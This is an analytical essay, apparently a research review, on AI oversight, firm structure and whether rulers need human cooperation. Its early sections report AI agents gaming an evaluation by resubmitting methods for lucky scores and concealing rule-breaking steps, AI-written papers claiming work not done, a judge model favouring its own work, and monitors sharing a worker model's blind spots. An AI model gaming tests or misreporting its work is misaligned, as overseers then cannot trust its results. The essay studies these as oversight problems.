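AI does well at tasks with measurable results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour, received a score from a separate evaluator and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers hid one test for each behaviour from the agents.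 The top-scoring methods improved the models on all ten hidden tests, so the improvement extended beyond the tests the agents knew about.

Twenty-eight experienced human researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also the highest scorer of about 150, so luck probably inflated its score.

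Even so, the experiment shows that oversight can be cheap when a test can replace human judgment. People chose the tests and rules but did not have to assess every method themselves. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. If checkers cost the same as researchers, 3,000 ten-minute checks would cost $2,000 with AI and $75,000 with people. But the tests still had to be protected against cheating, which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues detected in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and some concealed a step that broke the rules.

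*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) also found that AI did well on research with a measurable result. A model designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem, and another AI system carried them out. To reach the same score as the best human experts, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power for its experiments. Running the model cost about one-thirtieth as much as the experts did.

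### Judging work that has no score

Nobody can score a research proposal in the same way before doing the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could at least tell which proposals experienced people would prefer. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher rated one at least two points above the other.

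The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would manage 77%. Nearly all the other models, from eight suppliers, scored within the range that chance could explain, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models on general tests of how well AI works as an agent. Fable 5 was the only model that consistently did better when it could reason for longer, rising from 48% to 60%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. But strong results on other tasks did not guarantee good judgment about research proposals.

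Part of the weakness looks fixable. The Claude model had written each proposal in answer to a question. Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions right, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question right. On the pairs that shared a question, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised their scores on these pairs by 17 percentage points. A manager with the same bias would favour work that looked like a good response to the instructions, even if the instructions had missed something more important.

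The human benchmark is also unreliable. Baig and colleagues found that the researchers' preferences matched those of their peers only 53% of the time before the discussions, when judgements were counted regardless of confidence. A reader who commented on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the study can't show whether the experts' favourites were the best ones. Poor agreement among experts makes oversight harder whoever does it, because there is no reliable standard for testing the AI judge.

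In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) similarly found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This suggests that the owners of an AI-run organisation could cheaply check whether a factory met its output target, but would find it much harder to check whether the company should have built it.

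### Checkers that share the worker's mistakes

A company might try to make up for weak judges by using many of them. If 13 judges each had an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority vote would be right 77% of the time, which happens to match the human estimate in TASTE. But 13 copies of one model might all give the same answer, in which case the vote would be right only 60% of the time.

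Hadfield and Koh describe the same difficulty with AI agents that shop for people. If many agents make independent mistakes that average out, market prices can still reflect what people want. But if they all favour the same marketplace, adding more agents doesn't remove the bias.

The problem is worse when the checker is a copy of the worker. Suppose an AI workforce produces 1,000 faults, half from carelessness and half from things the model misunderstands. A copy catches 90% of the careless slips but none of the misunderstandings, because it misunderstands the same things. A model from another supplier catches 90% of both. The table shows how many faults remain if different checkers miss slips independently.

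| Checker | Slips left | Misunderstandings left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| Two copies | 5 | 500 | 505 |
| Another supplier's model | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A weaker model from another supplier (catches 60% of both) | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| One copy and another supplier's model (catches 90% of both) | 5 | 50 | 55 |

A second copy adds little, and even the weaker outside model leaves fewer faults undetected than the copy does. The figures are invented, so they do not show that an outside model is always better. If nearly all the faults were slips, a strong copy would do better than a weak outside model.

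In the experiment by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, the agents and the monitor that approved their code used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor might have missed cheating that the model does not classify as cheating, so the true rate could be higher than 2.4%. The hidden tests were a useful safeguard because they did not depend on the monitor's judgment.

A test at Carnegie Mellon University shows that an AI judge's verdicts can be hard to interpret when it also judges its own work. Nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, judged all 135 papers, including its own. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that 114 papers failed a check for scientific integrity, mostly because they described work that the system had not done. A judge can often catch this by comparing a paper with the logs of the system that wrote it, so an AI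 judge could save people a lot of reading.

But GPT-6 Astra passed 11 of its own 15 papers and only 10 of the other 120. It may have written the best papers. Human scientists agreed with it on scientific quality about two-thirds of the time, so it may also have favoured its own work. Having another developer's model judge the same papers would help show whether it did.

Shared mistakes could do the most damage when companies use AI to research how to make later AI systems safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this research could fail even if no AI system sabotages it. Much of the work is hard to supervise and could contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents overlook. The developers would then be wrongly confident that the next system was safe. Adding AI reviewers that miss the same errors could make this worse, because their agreement would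 look like confirmation.

Using independent suppliers reduces the risk but does not remove it. In the table's example, if the outside model shared a fifth of the misunderstandings, it would leave 190 faults instead of 100. Results from eight suppliers in TASTE suggest that a second supplier doesn't help much with work that no current model can judge. The company also has to show its work to another firm, and it may not want to if the work is secret.

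A company can estimate how independent two checkers are by planting faults and counting how many both miss. If each misses 10% and their errors are independent, about 1% of the faults should get past both. If 8% get past both, the second checker adds very little. This works only for faults that somebody thought to plant, so the company still needs people who can recognise a new kind of mistake.

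## Are firms growing larger and more centralised as AI spreads?

If AI removes agency costs, firms should grow larger and leave fewer decisions to local managers. If it mainly makes cooperation cheaper, people should start more small firms and buy more from one another. The table gives rough predictions for each of the four positions.

| What AI mainly does | Employees per firm | Largest firms' share of sales | Layers of management | New small firms |
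|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes agency costs | Could rise or fall | Rises | Fewer for a given size | Fewer survive |
| Frees a small group from needing others | Falls | Rises if the group owns the firms | Fewer | Unclear |
| Brings the principal-agent problem back in new forms | Falls, but people remain as checkers | Unclear | Fewer, up to a point | Unclear |
| Makes cooperation cheaper | Falls | Falls | Fewer | More |

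All four positions are compatible with fewer layers of management, so reports of companies cutting middle managers are weak evidence for any one of them over the others. Data on sales shares and new firms are more informative.

Headcount, revenue and control can also change independently. Suppose a coffee chain has 1,000 café staff, 50 people at headquarters and sales of $50 million. It sells the cafés to their managers as franchises and takes 6% of their sales. The chain now has 95% fewer employees and 94% less revenue, and the statistics show many new small firms, but headquarters still sets the menu, opening hours and staff rota through its software.

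### What earlier information technology did

The clearest examples of technology centralising decisions are two American retailers that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that forecast customer traffic and gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, what to bake, and when to call in extra staff or hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 its system was generating restocking orders for each store, and central managers decided what every store would sell.

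In both cases the technology clearly moved decisions from the shop to the head office, but how much it contributed to the decline of independent shops is less certain. Single-shop firms' share of US retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. Walmart didn't begin its satellite network until a third of the way through that period, and chains also get bulk discounts that have little to do with computers.

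Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest firms' share of US retail rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Most of the increase since 1990 came from retailers expanding into new areas. Such expansion can raise national concentration while giving local shoppers more choice. Suppose ten equally large towns each have one independent shop, and a chain opens in all of them and wins half the customers. The largest firm's national share rises from 10% to 50%, but every town now has two shops.

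The evidence from private equity is weaker still. In an "add-on" deal, a company that an investment fund already owns buys another, usually smaller, business. These deals rose from 43% of US buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020, and now cover businesses from opticians to car washes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this trend alongside the spread of information technology, but do not test whether one caused the other. Better software may have made it easier to run many small businesses together, but cheap borrowing also encouraged buyouts, and small acquisitions often escape antitrust review. Common ownership also doesn't necessarily centralise decisions, since a fund can buy a hundred opticians and let each run its own shop.

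Studies that compare firms provide better evidence. Firms that invested more in information technology grew larger, mainly in sales rather than headcount, and large investments in software predicted later gains in market share. Well-run firms may both buy more software and grow faster, so technology may not explain the whole difference. Still, this is the best historical support for the prediction that giant firms will emerge, and it suggests that their workforces might grow more slowly than their sales.

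*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues which found that information technology tends to decentralise firms while communication technology centralises them. One explanation is that a good database helps workers solve problems alone, while a phone makes it easy to ask the boss. AI can both answer workers' questions and report to headquarters, so this research does not settle which effect will be stronger.

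### Which firms use AI, and whether they pull ahead

Large companies have been quick to buy AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that the top 5% of publicly traded firms by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. The gap was 11.3 points when the study ranked firms within their own industry. But larger adopters used it less per employee, and the study did not cover small private firms.

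*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) reports that a US government survey from September 2023 to February 2024 found higher AI use in both large and young firms. If AI gives its users an advantage, it could therefore help both large firms and their younger competitors.

Few large companies have yet built AI deeply into their work. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) puts the share at 5.7% in 2025, up from 1% in 2022. That is fewer than 30 of the roughly 500 large American companies in the index. Deep adopters were about 6% more profitable than non-adopters, but firms in the early stages were 1% to 3% less profitable. This could mean that AI lowers profits at first and raises them later, or that only firms that were already doing well got past the early stages. So few deep adopters could hardly have changed industry-wide concentration much yet.

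The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) distinguishes firms that use AI from firms that develop it. Adopting non-generative AI, such as systems that forecast demand, was not associated with a significant increase in market power. But sales were more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated, and firms with AI patents raised their prices faster relative to their costs, especially in information and communication technology. The OECD has only descriptive evidence on generative AI, which produces text, images and code. This evidence suggests opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms that already have strong capabilities.

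So far, concentration seems more closely linked to making AI than to using it. The prediction of giant firms also covers firms that use AI, including steel makers and café chains, and the OECD results give it little support. But they do not refute it, because they concern earlier AI, which could not do a manager's job.

US firms that invested in earlier AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mostly because they developed more new products, according to research by Tania Babina and colleagues cited in *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025). By contrast, with information technology, sales grew much more than headcount. Firms may need more people when they use AI to create products, even if they don't when they use it to run existing shops.

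None of these studies measures who makes decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's open questions include whether a firm that adopts AI then takes decisions away from its local managers.

### Fewer layers of management

Companies are cutting managers. Nolan (2025), in *AI is already upending the corporate org chart*, names Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey among those removing layers of middle management. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, reports that about 41% of employees surveyed by the consulting firm Korn Ferry said their company had trimmed its management layers in the previous year. Employees may know about the cuts without knowing whether AI was the reason.

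In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) used online CVs from 2016 to 2023 to measure the number of management layers at more than 3,100 US public firms. If employees often move from one job to another but seldom move back, the second job probably ranks higher. They grouped jobs of similar rank into layers and found an average of ten per firm.

To test the effect of AI, Ewens and Giroud followed 1,491 of these firms over time and compared their number of layers with the share of their job adverts requiring AI skills. A rise of ten percentage points in that share went with about 6% fewer layers, or 9.4 instead of ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 12% to a rise of just under 1%, so the result is suggestive at best. A rise of one point would go with a fall of only 0.6%.

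The data mostly predate generative AI, and job adverts show when a firm recruits AI specialists but not when its office staff start using chatbots. Competition could also explain part of the result. Ewens and Giroud found that firms facing greater threats in their product markets had flatter hierarchies, and such firms might also adopt AI sooner.

The number of management layers can also stay the same while a firm grows, so a firm that AI had made much larger might look no flatter than before. A firm with 1,000 workers has three layers of managers if each manager oversees ten people. If AI let each manager oversee 20, the firm could grow to 8,000 workers without adding a layer. Growth does add layers when each manager oversees the same number of people as before, and pharmaceutical firms had about 4% more layers after the Covid pandemic raised demand for their products.

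In the same data, firms with more layers of management had lower revenue per employee but higher profit margins, so flatter firms are not always more profitable. Ewens and Giroud suggest that managers produce nothing directly but help others solve difficult problems.

### How many people one manager could oversee

Farach, who works at Microsoft, models how far AI could widen a manager's span of control, the number of people the manager oversees. Each subordinate takes up a fraction *c* of the manager's time, so the largest possible span is 1/*c*. AI reduces *c* by taking over routine coordination, but some decisions still need a person because they have serious consequences and nobody can cheaply try out the alternatives first. In a newsroom, for example, AI can write up routine news, but publishing a disputed story remains an editor's decision. These decisions set a floor, *f*, below which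 *c* cannot fall. Leaving out a scaling constant, the model is

$$c = f + \frac{c_0 - f}{1 + K s^{\beta}}.$$

Here *c*₀ is the time each subordinate takes without AI, *K* is the amount of AI and *s* is the manager's skill, from just above 0 to 1. AI helps all managers about equally when the exponent β is near zero, and mainly helps the most skilled when β is large.

Suppose each subordinate takes up 30% of a manager's time without AI. The table compares a star manager (*s* = 1) with an ordinary one (*s* = 0.5). The star's floor is 6% throughout.

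| Manager | Span without AI | Span at *K* = 10 | Span with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 3.3 | 12.2 | 16.7 |
| Ordinary, AI helps both about equally (β = 0.2), floor 6% | 3.3 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Ordinary, AI mainly helps the star (β = 3), floor 6% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Ordinary, AI mainly helps the star (β = 3), floor 12% | 3.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 |

If AI helps both managers about equally, they gain together. If it mainly helps the star, the star soon runs a team twice as large, but the ordinary manager eventually catches up as long as both need the same minimum time per subordinate. The gap lasts only if those minimums differ, for example because the star needs half as much time per subordinate for the difficult decisions.

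In the model, managers with larger teams earn more. With Farach's settings, the star in the last row would earn about 79% more than the ordinary manager at *K* = 10 but only 57% more in the long run. Inequality during the transition can therefore exceed its final level. An earlier version of the paper had no floor, so skilled managers' advantage kept growing. In the current version, the floors determine the final level of inequality, and whom AI helps most affects how inequality changes along the way.

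The number of jobs also depends on whether easier coordination makes new kinds of work worthwhile. Farach simulates a newsroom with 20 managers and 400 potential employees, of whom 67 have jobs before AI arrives. At *K* = 10 with no floor, all 400 have jobs in the "Rising Tide" case, where AI helps managers broadly and creates new work. In "Winner Takes All", where AI mainly helps the stars and creates no new work, 200 have jobs. With a floor of 6%, the numbers fall to 234 and 138, because managers lack the time for more staff.

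A floor would also limit how flat a firm could become. By the model's formula, a firm with a million workers needs twelve layers if each manager oversees 3.3 people, and five if each oversees 16.7. Without a floor, enough AI would let one manager oversee the whole firm, which is close to Patel's picture of an AI chief executive that reviews everything. A high floor fits the view that the principal-agent problem will persist and owners will still need people to check important work.

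Nobody has measured these floors, and Farach presents the numbers as illustrations. Some evidence suggests that AI still struggles with such decisions. In a benchmark by Pan and colleagues that Farach cites, AI models chose correctly between two ways to continue a project 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21.0% when it would emerge only after much more work. Training one model improved its accuracy on new engineering decisions by 17.9 percentage points, so the floor may well fall as AI improves. A firm could also hire more managers, which Farach's model does not allow, and the floor would then raise the firm's costs without limiting its size.

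### More new firms, with fewer people

The strongest evidence against a simple move towards giant firms comes from China. Cai and colleagues analysed more than 12 million new firms registered from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into areas of about five square kilometres and compared those that had produced AI patents before 2020 with others in the same city. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the areas with AI patents each gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. In total, that is about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in the country.

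The whole increase came from small firms (registered capital below one million yuan), while fewer large firms were started. Founding teams shrank, and a larger share of founders had not started a firm in the previous three years. This fits the view that AI lets individuals do things that used to require an organisation.

China also lifted most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, which could have set off a wave of new businesses. The study compares areas within the same city, which removes any effect the whole city shared. When the researchers repeated the analysis with patents unrelated to AI, the effect largely disappeared, so a general recovery in innovative districts is an unlikely explanation. But registering a firm is easy, and the study does not show how much these firms went on to sell.

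Evidence on the success of solo founders is mixed. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) studied 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new digital products for users to vote on. Between 2022 and 2025, solo launches grew nearly 90% more than team launches. Most solo launches were brief experiments, and the share of solo products with no update within a year rose from 95.1% to 97%.

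Teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53% after ChatGPT's release, while their share of all launches fell by two percentage points. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI makes it easier to start but does not replace the varied knowledge of a good team. They may be right, but the top ten also became harder to enter because the number of launches roughly doubled. Teams were already more common near the top, so their share could have risen even if AI helped them no more than it helped solo founders. Teams can also ask more friends for votes than a solo founder can.

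New firms that do hire are employing fewer people. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes a study of nearly 95,000 US start-ups founded from 2018 to 2021. The start-ups whose work was easiest for AI tools to do cut employment by about 8% after ChatGPT's release, yet still raised money and reached other milestones. In payroll data from Gusto's *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, San Francisco Bay Area businesses founded in 2024 had about 16% fewer employees after a year than those founded in 2023. The gap was about 10% in other technology hubs, and Gusto found no gap in industries where AI tools are less useful.

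Larger falls in headcount probably have other causes as well. The Angel Capital Association's *Is AI Reducing Startup Hiring?* reports that software start-ups raising their first large round of venture capital had an average of 22 employees in 2022 and 15 in 2024. It attributes much of the drop to scarcer funding, although many founders said AI had let them delay hiring.

Revenue per employee can make small AI-based firms look more efficient than they are. The blog post *Do AI-enabled companies need fewer people?* reports that their teams are 40% smaller than those of other software companies. With equal revenue, they would have 67% more revenue per employee. Suppose a company with $10 million in revenue cuts its staff from 50 to 30 and spends everything it saves on AI services. Its revenue per employee rises from $200,000 to about $333,000, but its profit stays the same and it depends more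 on its AI supplier.

The new firms may not stay independent either. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* notes that large incumbents frequently acquire AI start-ups, so a wave of small firms could end up enlarging the biggest ones. The founder of a smaller team also needs fewer people's cooperation. This matters little in a start-up whose customers can easily go elsewhere, but it would matter more if a dominant company kept its sales while shedding most of its staff.

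## How much have rulers been held back by needing people to cooperate?

Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would free a ruler from a restraint only if those people had been restraining rulers. Failed coups, protest movements and oil states offer evidence on whether they did, although no ruler has ever governed entirely without other people.

### Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991 the head of the KGB, the Soviet defence minister and their allies put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest in Crimea and announced that they were taking power. They wanted to stop a treaty that would have decentralised the Soviet Union. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, led the resistance from the parliament building in Moscow. Demonstrators surrounded the plotters' tanks, and key army units eventually disobeyed orders and sided with Yeltsin (Savranskaya, *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow,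 20 Years Later*, 2011).

Pavel Grachev, the commander of the paratroopers, was one of those who disobeyed. By his account in The Moscow Times (2011), a deputy defence minister ordered him to arrest Yeltsin on the first evening. He and all his deputies refused, although they knew they would face a military tribunal if the coup succeeded. The KGB's special forces, the Alpha Group, also refused. In the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men Who Had the Guts*, Yeltsin says that superiors threatened about 20 Alpha commanders with execution, one by one, and none gave in. The plotters postponed the assault on parliament four times, from 6 p.m. to 3 a.m. It never took place, and the coup soon collapsed.

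Both men told these stories after their side had won. Grachev also testified that he had joined KGB officials in planning sessions before the coup. On the first day he let the plotters believe that his men controlled the parliament building, while telling Yeltsin that they were there to protect it. He seems more to have been waiting to see who would win than refusing on principle.

### What officers expect of one another

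In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh draws on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concludes that most officers mainly try to join the side they expect other officers to join, because they want to avoid a civil war and backing the loser is dangerous. Plotters therefore have to persuade the army that the coup has already succeeded, which is why they seize radio stations.

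Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, explains how Singh applies this to Moscow. The plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, but his side spread false reports that a great many soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey, and called off the attack.

A simple model shows how expectations can outweigh opinions. Suppose that ending up on the losing side costs an officer 50, and that joining a coup the officer dislikes costs a further *d*. If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, joining has an expected cost of 50(1 − *p*) + *d*, and refusing has an expected cost of 50*p*. The officer joins if

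$$p > \frac{50 + d}{100}.$$

| Officer's view of the coup | *d* | Joins if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| Favours it | −20 | 30% |
| Indifferent | 0 | 50% |
| Dislikes it | 20 | 70% |
| Strongly dislikes it | 40 | 90% |
| Would rather be shot than join | over 50 | never |

Officers decide whether to join a coup based on whether they expect it to succeed, even when that goes against their own preference. An army full of officers who dislike the coup will carry it out if a broadcast convinces everyone that it has an 80% chance of success, and an army that favours it will stay in barracks if everyone thinks the chance is 20%.

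Orbach accepts most of this theory but argues that Singh underrates conviction. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers seized central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered the revolt put down, and no one who mattered would still support it. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a major television station, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. In the model, conviction can raise *d* above 50 for some officers, which gives everyone else reason to expect the coup to fail.

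Subordinates' convictions can also protect a tyrant. Hitler depended on his officers' cooperation, and almost all of them cooperated. When some of them tried to overthrow him in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive. Once the radio announced that he had survived, even supporters of the plot began to desert it.

AI soldiers that simply obeyed their commander would do so whichever side they expected to win, and rumours of desertion would not make them hesitate. A plotter with such a force would therefore not need to bluff, and a defender could not defeat it by bluffing.

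### Protest and defection

Soldiers also have to choose a side when the challenge comes from the public instead of the army. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to topple a regime, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. In this kind of statistical model, such a figure usually refers to odds, so a fourfold increase would raise a 30% chance of success to about 63%.

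Some of this effect is probably reverse causation. If Singh is right, soldiers abandon a regime because they think it is about to fall, so defections would accompany success even if they did little to cause it. Stephan and Chenoweth also found no significant effect of nonviolent methods on the likelihood of defections, though they had expected an increase.

"Why Civil Resistance Works" acknowledges that its data probably miss nonviolent campaigns that governments crushed at the start. If there were 50 unrecorded failures for every 100 recorded nonviolent campaigns, their true success rate would be 35% instead of 53%. The data on violent campaigns have a similar gap, because the main source counts only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The comparison between nonviolent and violent campaigns may therefore be more reliable than either success rate.

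Campaigns have since succeeded less often. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that under 34% of nonviolent revolutions and 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost about 90% of the time since 2010. This figure is not directly comparable with Chenoweth's, which also cover campaigns for independence and against leaders generally.

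Chenoweth's explanation has also changed. In 2020 Chenoweth mostly blamed the movements, which had become smaller and relied too much on demonstrations instead of strikes. Average participation at a campaign's peak had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%. But in a 2025 speech, reproduced in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth pointed out that armed movements were failing more often too, which suggests that opponents of both kinds of movement had become better at defeating them. If so, popular resistance was already becoming less effective while rulers still relied on human soldiers.

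Most rulers can find someone willing to use lethal force against protesters. According to Peace Science Digest, 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 have met with some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to fire on demonstrators. But in 2011, needing soldiers did not stop Bahrain's government from crushing a nonviolent movement, or Syria's Bashar al-Assad from answering one with military force and later chemical weapons.

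These figures may still understate how much the need for cooperation restrains rulers, because they cover only conflicts that broke out. A president who expects the army to refuse an unlawful order will probably not give it, so there is no conflict to record. This deterrence is probably strongest in established democracies, where coups are rarest. Nobody can measure it directly, but people in those countries would miss it more than any other part of the restraint on their rulers.

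### Rulers who need few taxpayers

Rulers also need people to produce things they can tax. Oil states are the best test of what happens when rulers don't depend on that production. Political scientists call a state that lives mainly on income from a resource a "rentier state". They call the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow slowly, stay poor or remain undemocratic the "resource curse". One explanation is that a ruler with oil gains little from schools or courts that would make citizens more productive, and that citizens who pay little tax have less to bargain with.

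Cross-country evidence on whether oil makes countries less democratic is disputed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for rising oil income to make them more autocratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil harmed democracy only from the 1970s, when governments took control of it from foreign companies. On this view, oil freed rulers from relying on taxpayers only once the rulers received most of the money.

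Findings about growth depend heavily on what researchers measure. Suppose two countries each earn 1,000 per person from oil, and the rest of the economy produces 9,000 per person in one and 1,000 in the other. Oil makes up 10% of the first economy and 50% of the second. Researchers who rank countries by oil's share of the economy will find that "dependent" countries are poor, even if oil did no harm.

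Rulers with similar resource income can also treat their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that the main reason for the difference is that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as most Gulf monarchies did.

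Norway escaped the curse without such a threat. It has put its oil income into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts, a critical press and little corruption, well before it found oil. Consistent with this, Masi and Ricciuti found in a 2019 study that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

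### AI as a resource

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI able to do everyone's job would be more like oil than like earlier machines. A few companies and states would control it, and it would earn them money without much help from the public. Governments would rely on taxes from AI companies, and would have no financial reason to educate people or support them when they lost their jobs. Drago and Laine suggest watching where tax revenue comes from. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

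They expect the AI version to be worse for two reasons. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them because oil runs out, whereas AI does not. Rulers of oil states also still need soldiers, officials and some workers, whom AI and robots could replace. They also doubt that Oman's route would remain possible, because a government with advanced surveillance and autonomous drones could spot or defeat nearly any revolt.

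AI differs from oil in at least one hopeful way, because it could earn a government far more per person. Suppose a good standard of living costs $20,000 a person. Equatorial Guinea's rulers, with about $8,000 a person from resources, could not have provided it for everyone even by spending all of that income. If AI earned a government $200,000 a person, it could provide it with a tenth of that income. Even a rather selfish ruler might pay that. Drago and Laine answer that governments compete, and one that spent money on its citizens could fall behind a rival that spent it on more AI. That would matter most for countries in an arms race, and much less for a country with no serious rival.

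AI also differs from oil in who receives the money. The ruler of an oil state often owns the wells, but private companies develop most advanced AI. A government that lived on their taxes would still need taxpayers, though far fewer, and a handful of companies could bargain much harder than millions of workers. Ordinary people would lose influence, but some of it might go to the companies rather than the ruler.

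Norway is also less reassuring than it seems. A reader of the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions made the difference. Even if they did, Norway raises about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and people run its courts and ministries. Its experience suggests that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but no oil state has shown what a democracy does when its government needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their work.

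### Loyal or competent subordinates

Dependence on people also makes autocratic governments less capable. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) argues that one reason is that competent ministers are more dangerous to a ruler, because they are better at judging when a plot would succeed. Weak rulers therefore prefer mediocre ministers.

For example, suppose plotters need a minister's help. The minister gains 10 by joining a plot that succeeds and loses 30 by joining one that fails, so joining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 75%. The minister examines each plot and judges whether it will work. The table shows how likely a plot is to succeed when the minister thinks it will work.

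| Minister's judgments that are correct | Weak ruler (20% of plots would succeed) | Secure ruler (10% would succeed) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 69% | 50% |
| 95% | 83% | 68% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% |

A weak ruler is safe with a minister who is right 90% of the time, because that minister never trusts a plot enough to join it. A minister who is right 95% of the time will join, and each plot then has a 19% chance of bringing the ruler down. Even if the better minister raised the value of ruling from 100 to 120, the weak ruler would do better with the other one, because an 81% chance of keeping 120 is worth only about 97. A secure ruler can safely employ the better minister.

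An AI minister whose only goals were the ruler's would remove this trade-off between competence and loyalty. It could be as skilled as possible at assessing plots, because plotters could offer it nothing to change sides. Insecure dictators would gain the most, since they have had to put up with the worst advice. Their subjects might get better-run hospitals, but they might also be persecuted more thoroughly.

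A ruler who cannot tell whose aims an AI serves again faces a trade-off between loyalty and competence. A highly capable system secretly loyal to its developer would be more dangerous to the ruler than any disloyal minister. A ruler who feared this might choose an older, weaker model, much as earlier rulers chose mediocre ministers. The ruler might also face the same trade-off in choosing engineers to maintain the system.

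### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on what AI has already done for rulers concerns facial recognition, which is much less capable than AI that could run an organisation. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied its use in China. According to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, the study combined data on 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

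They found that local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. To test whether it worked, they looked at the effect of weather, which makes protest more or less likely for reasons unrelated to the police. Simply comparing places with more and less of the technology would have been misleading, because police bought it where they expected trouble. Good protest weather raised unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology. An increase in facial recognition of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much places differ, cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut it by at least half, but cameras alone did not reduce it.

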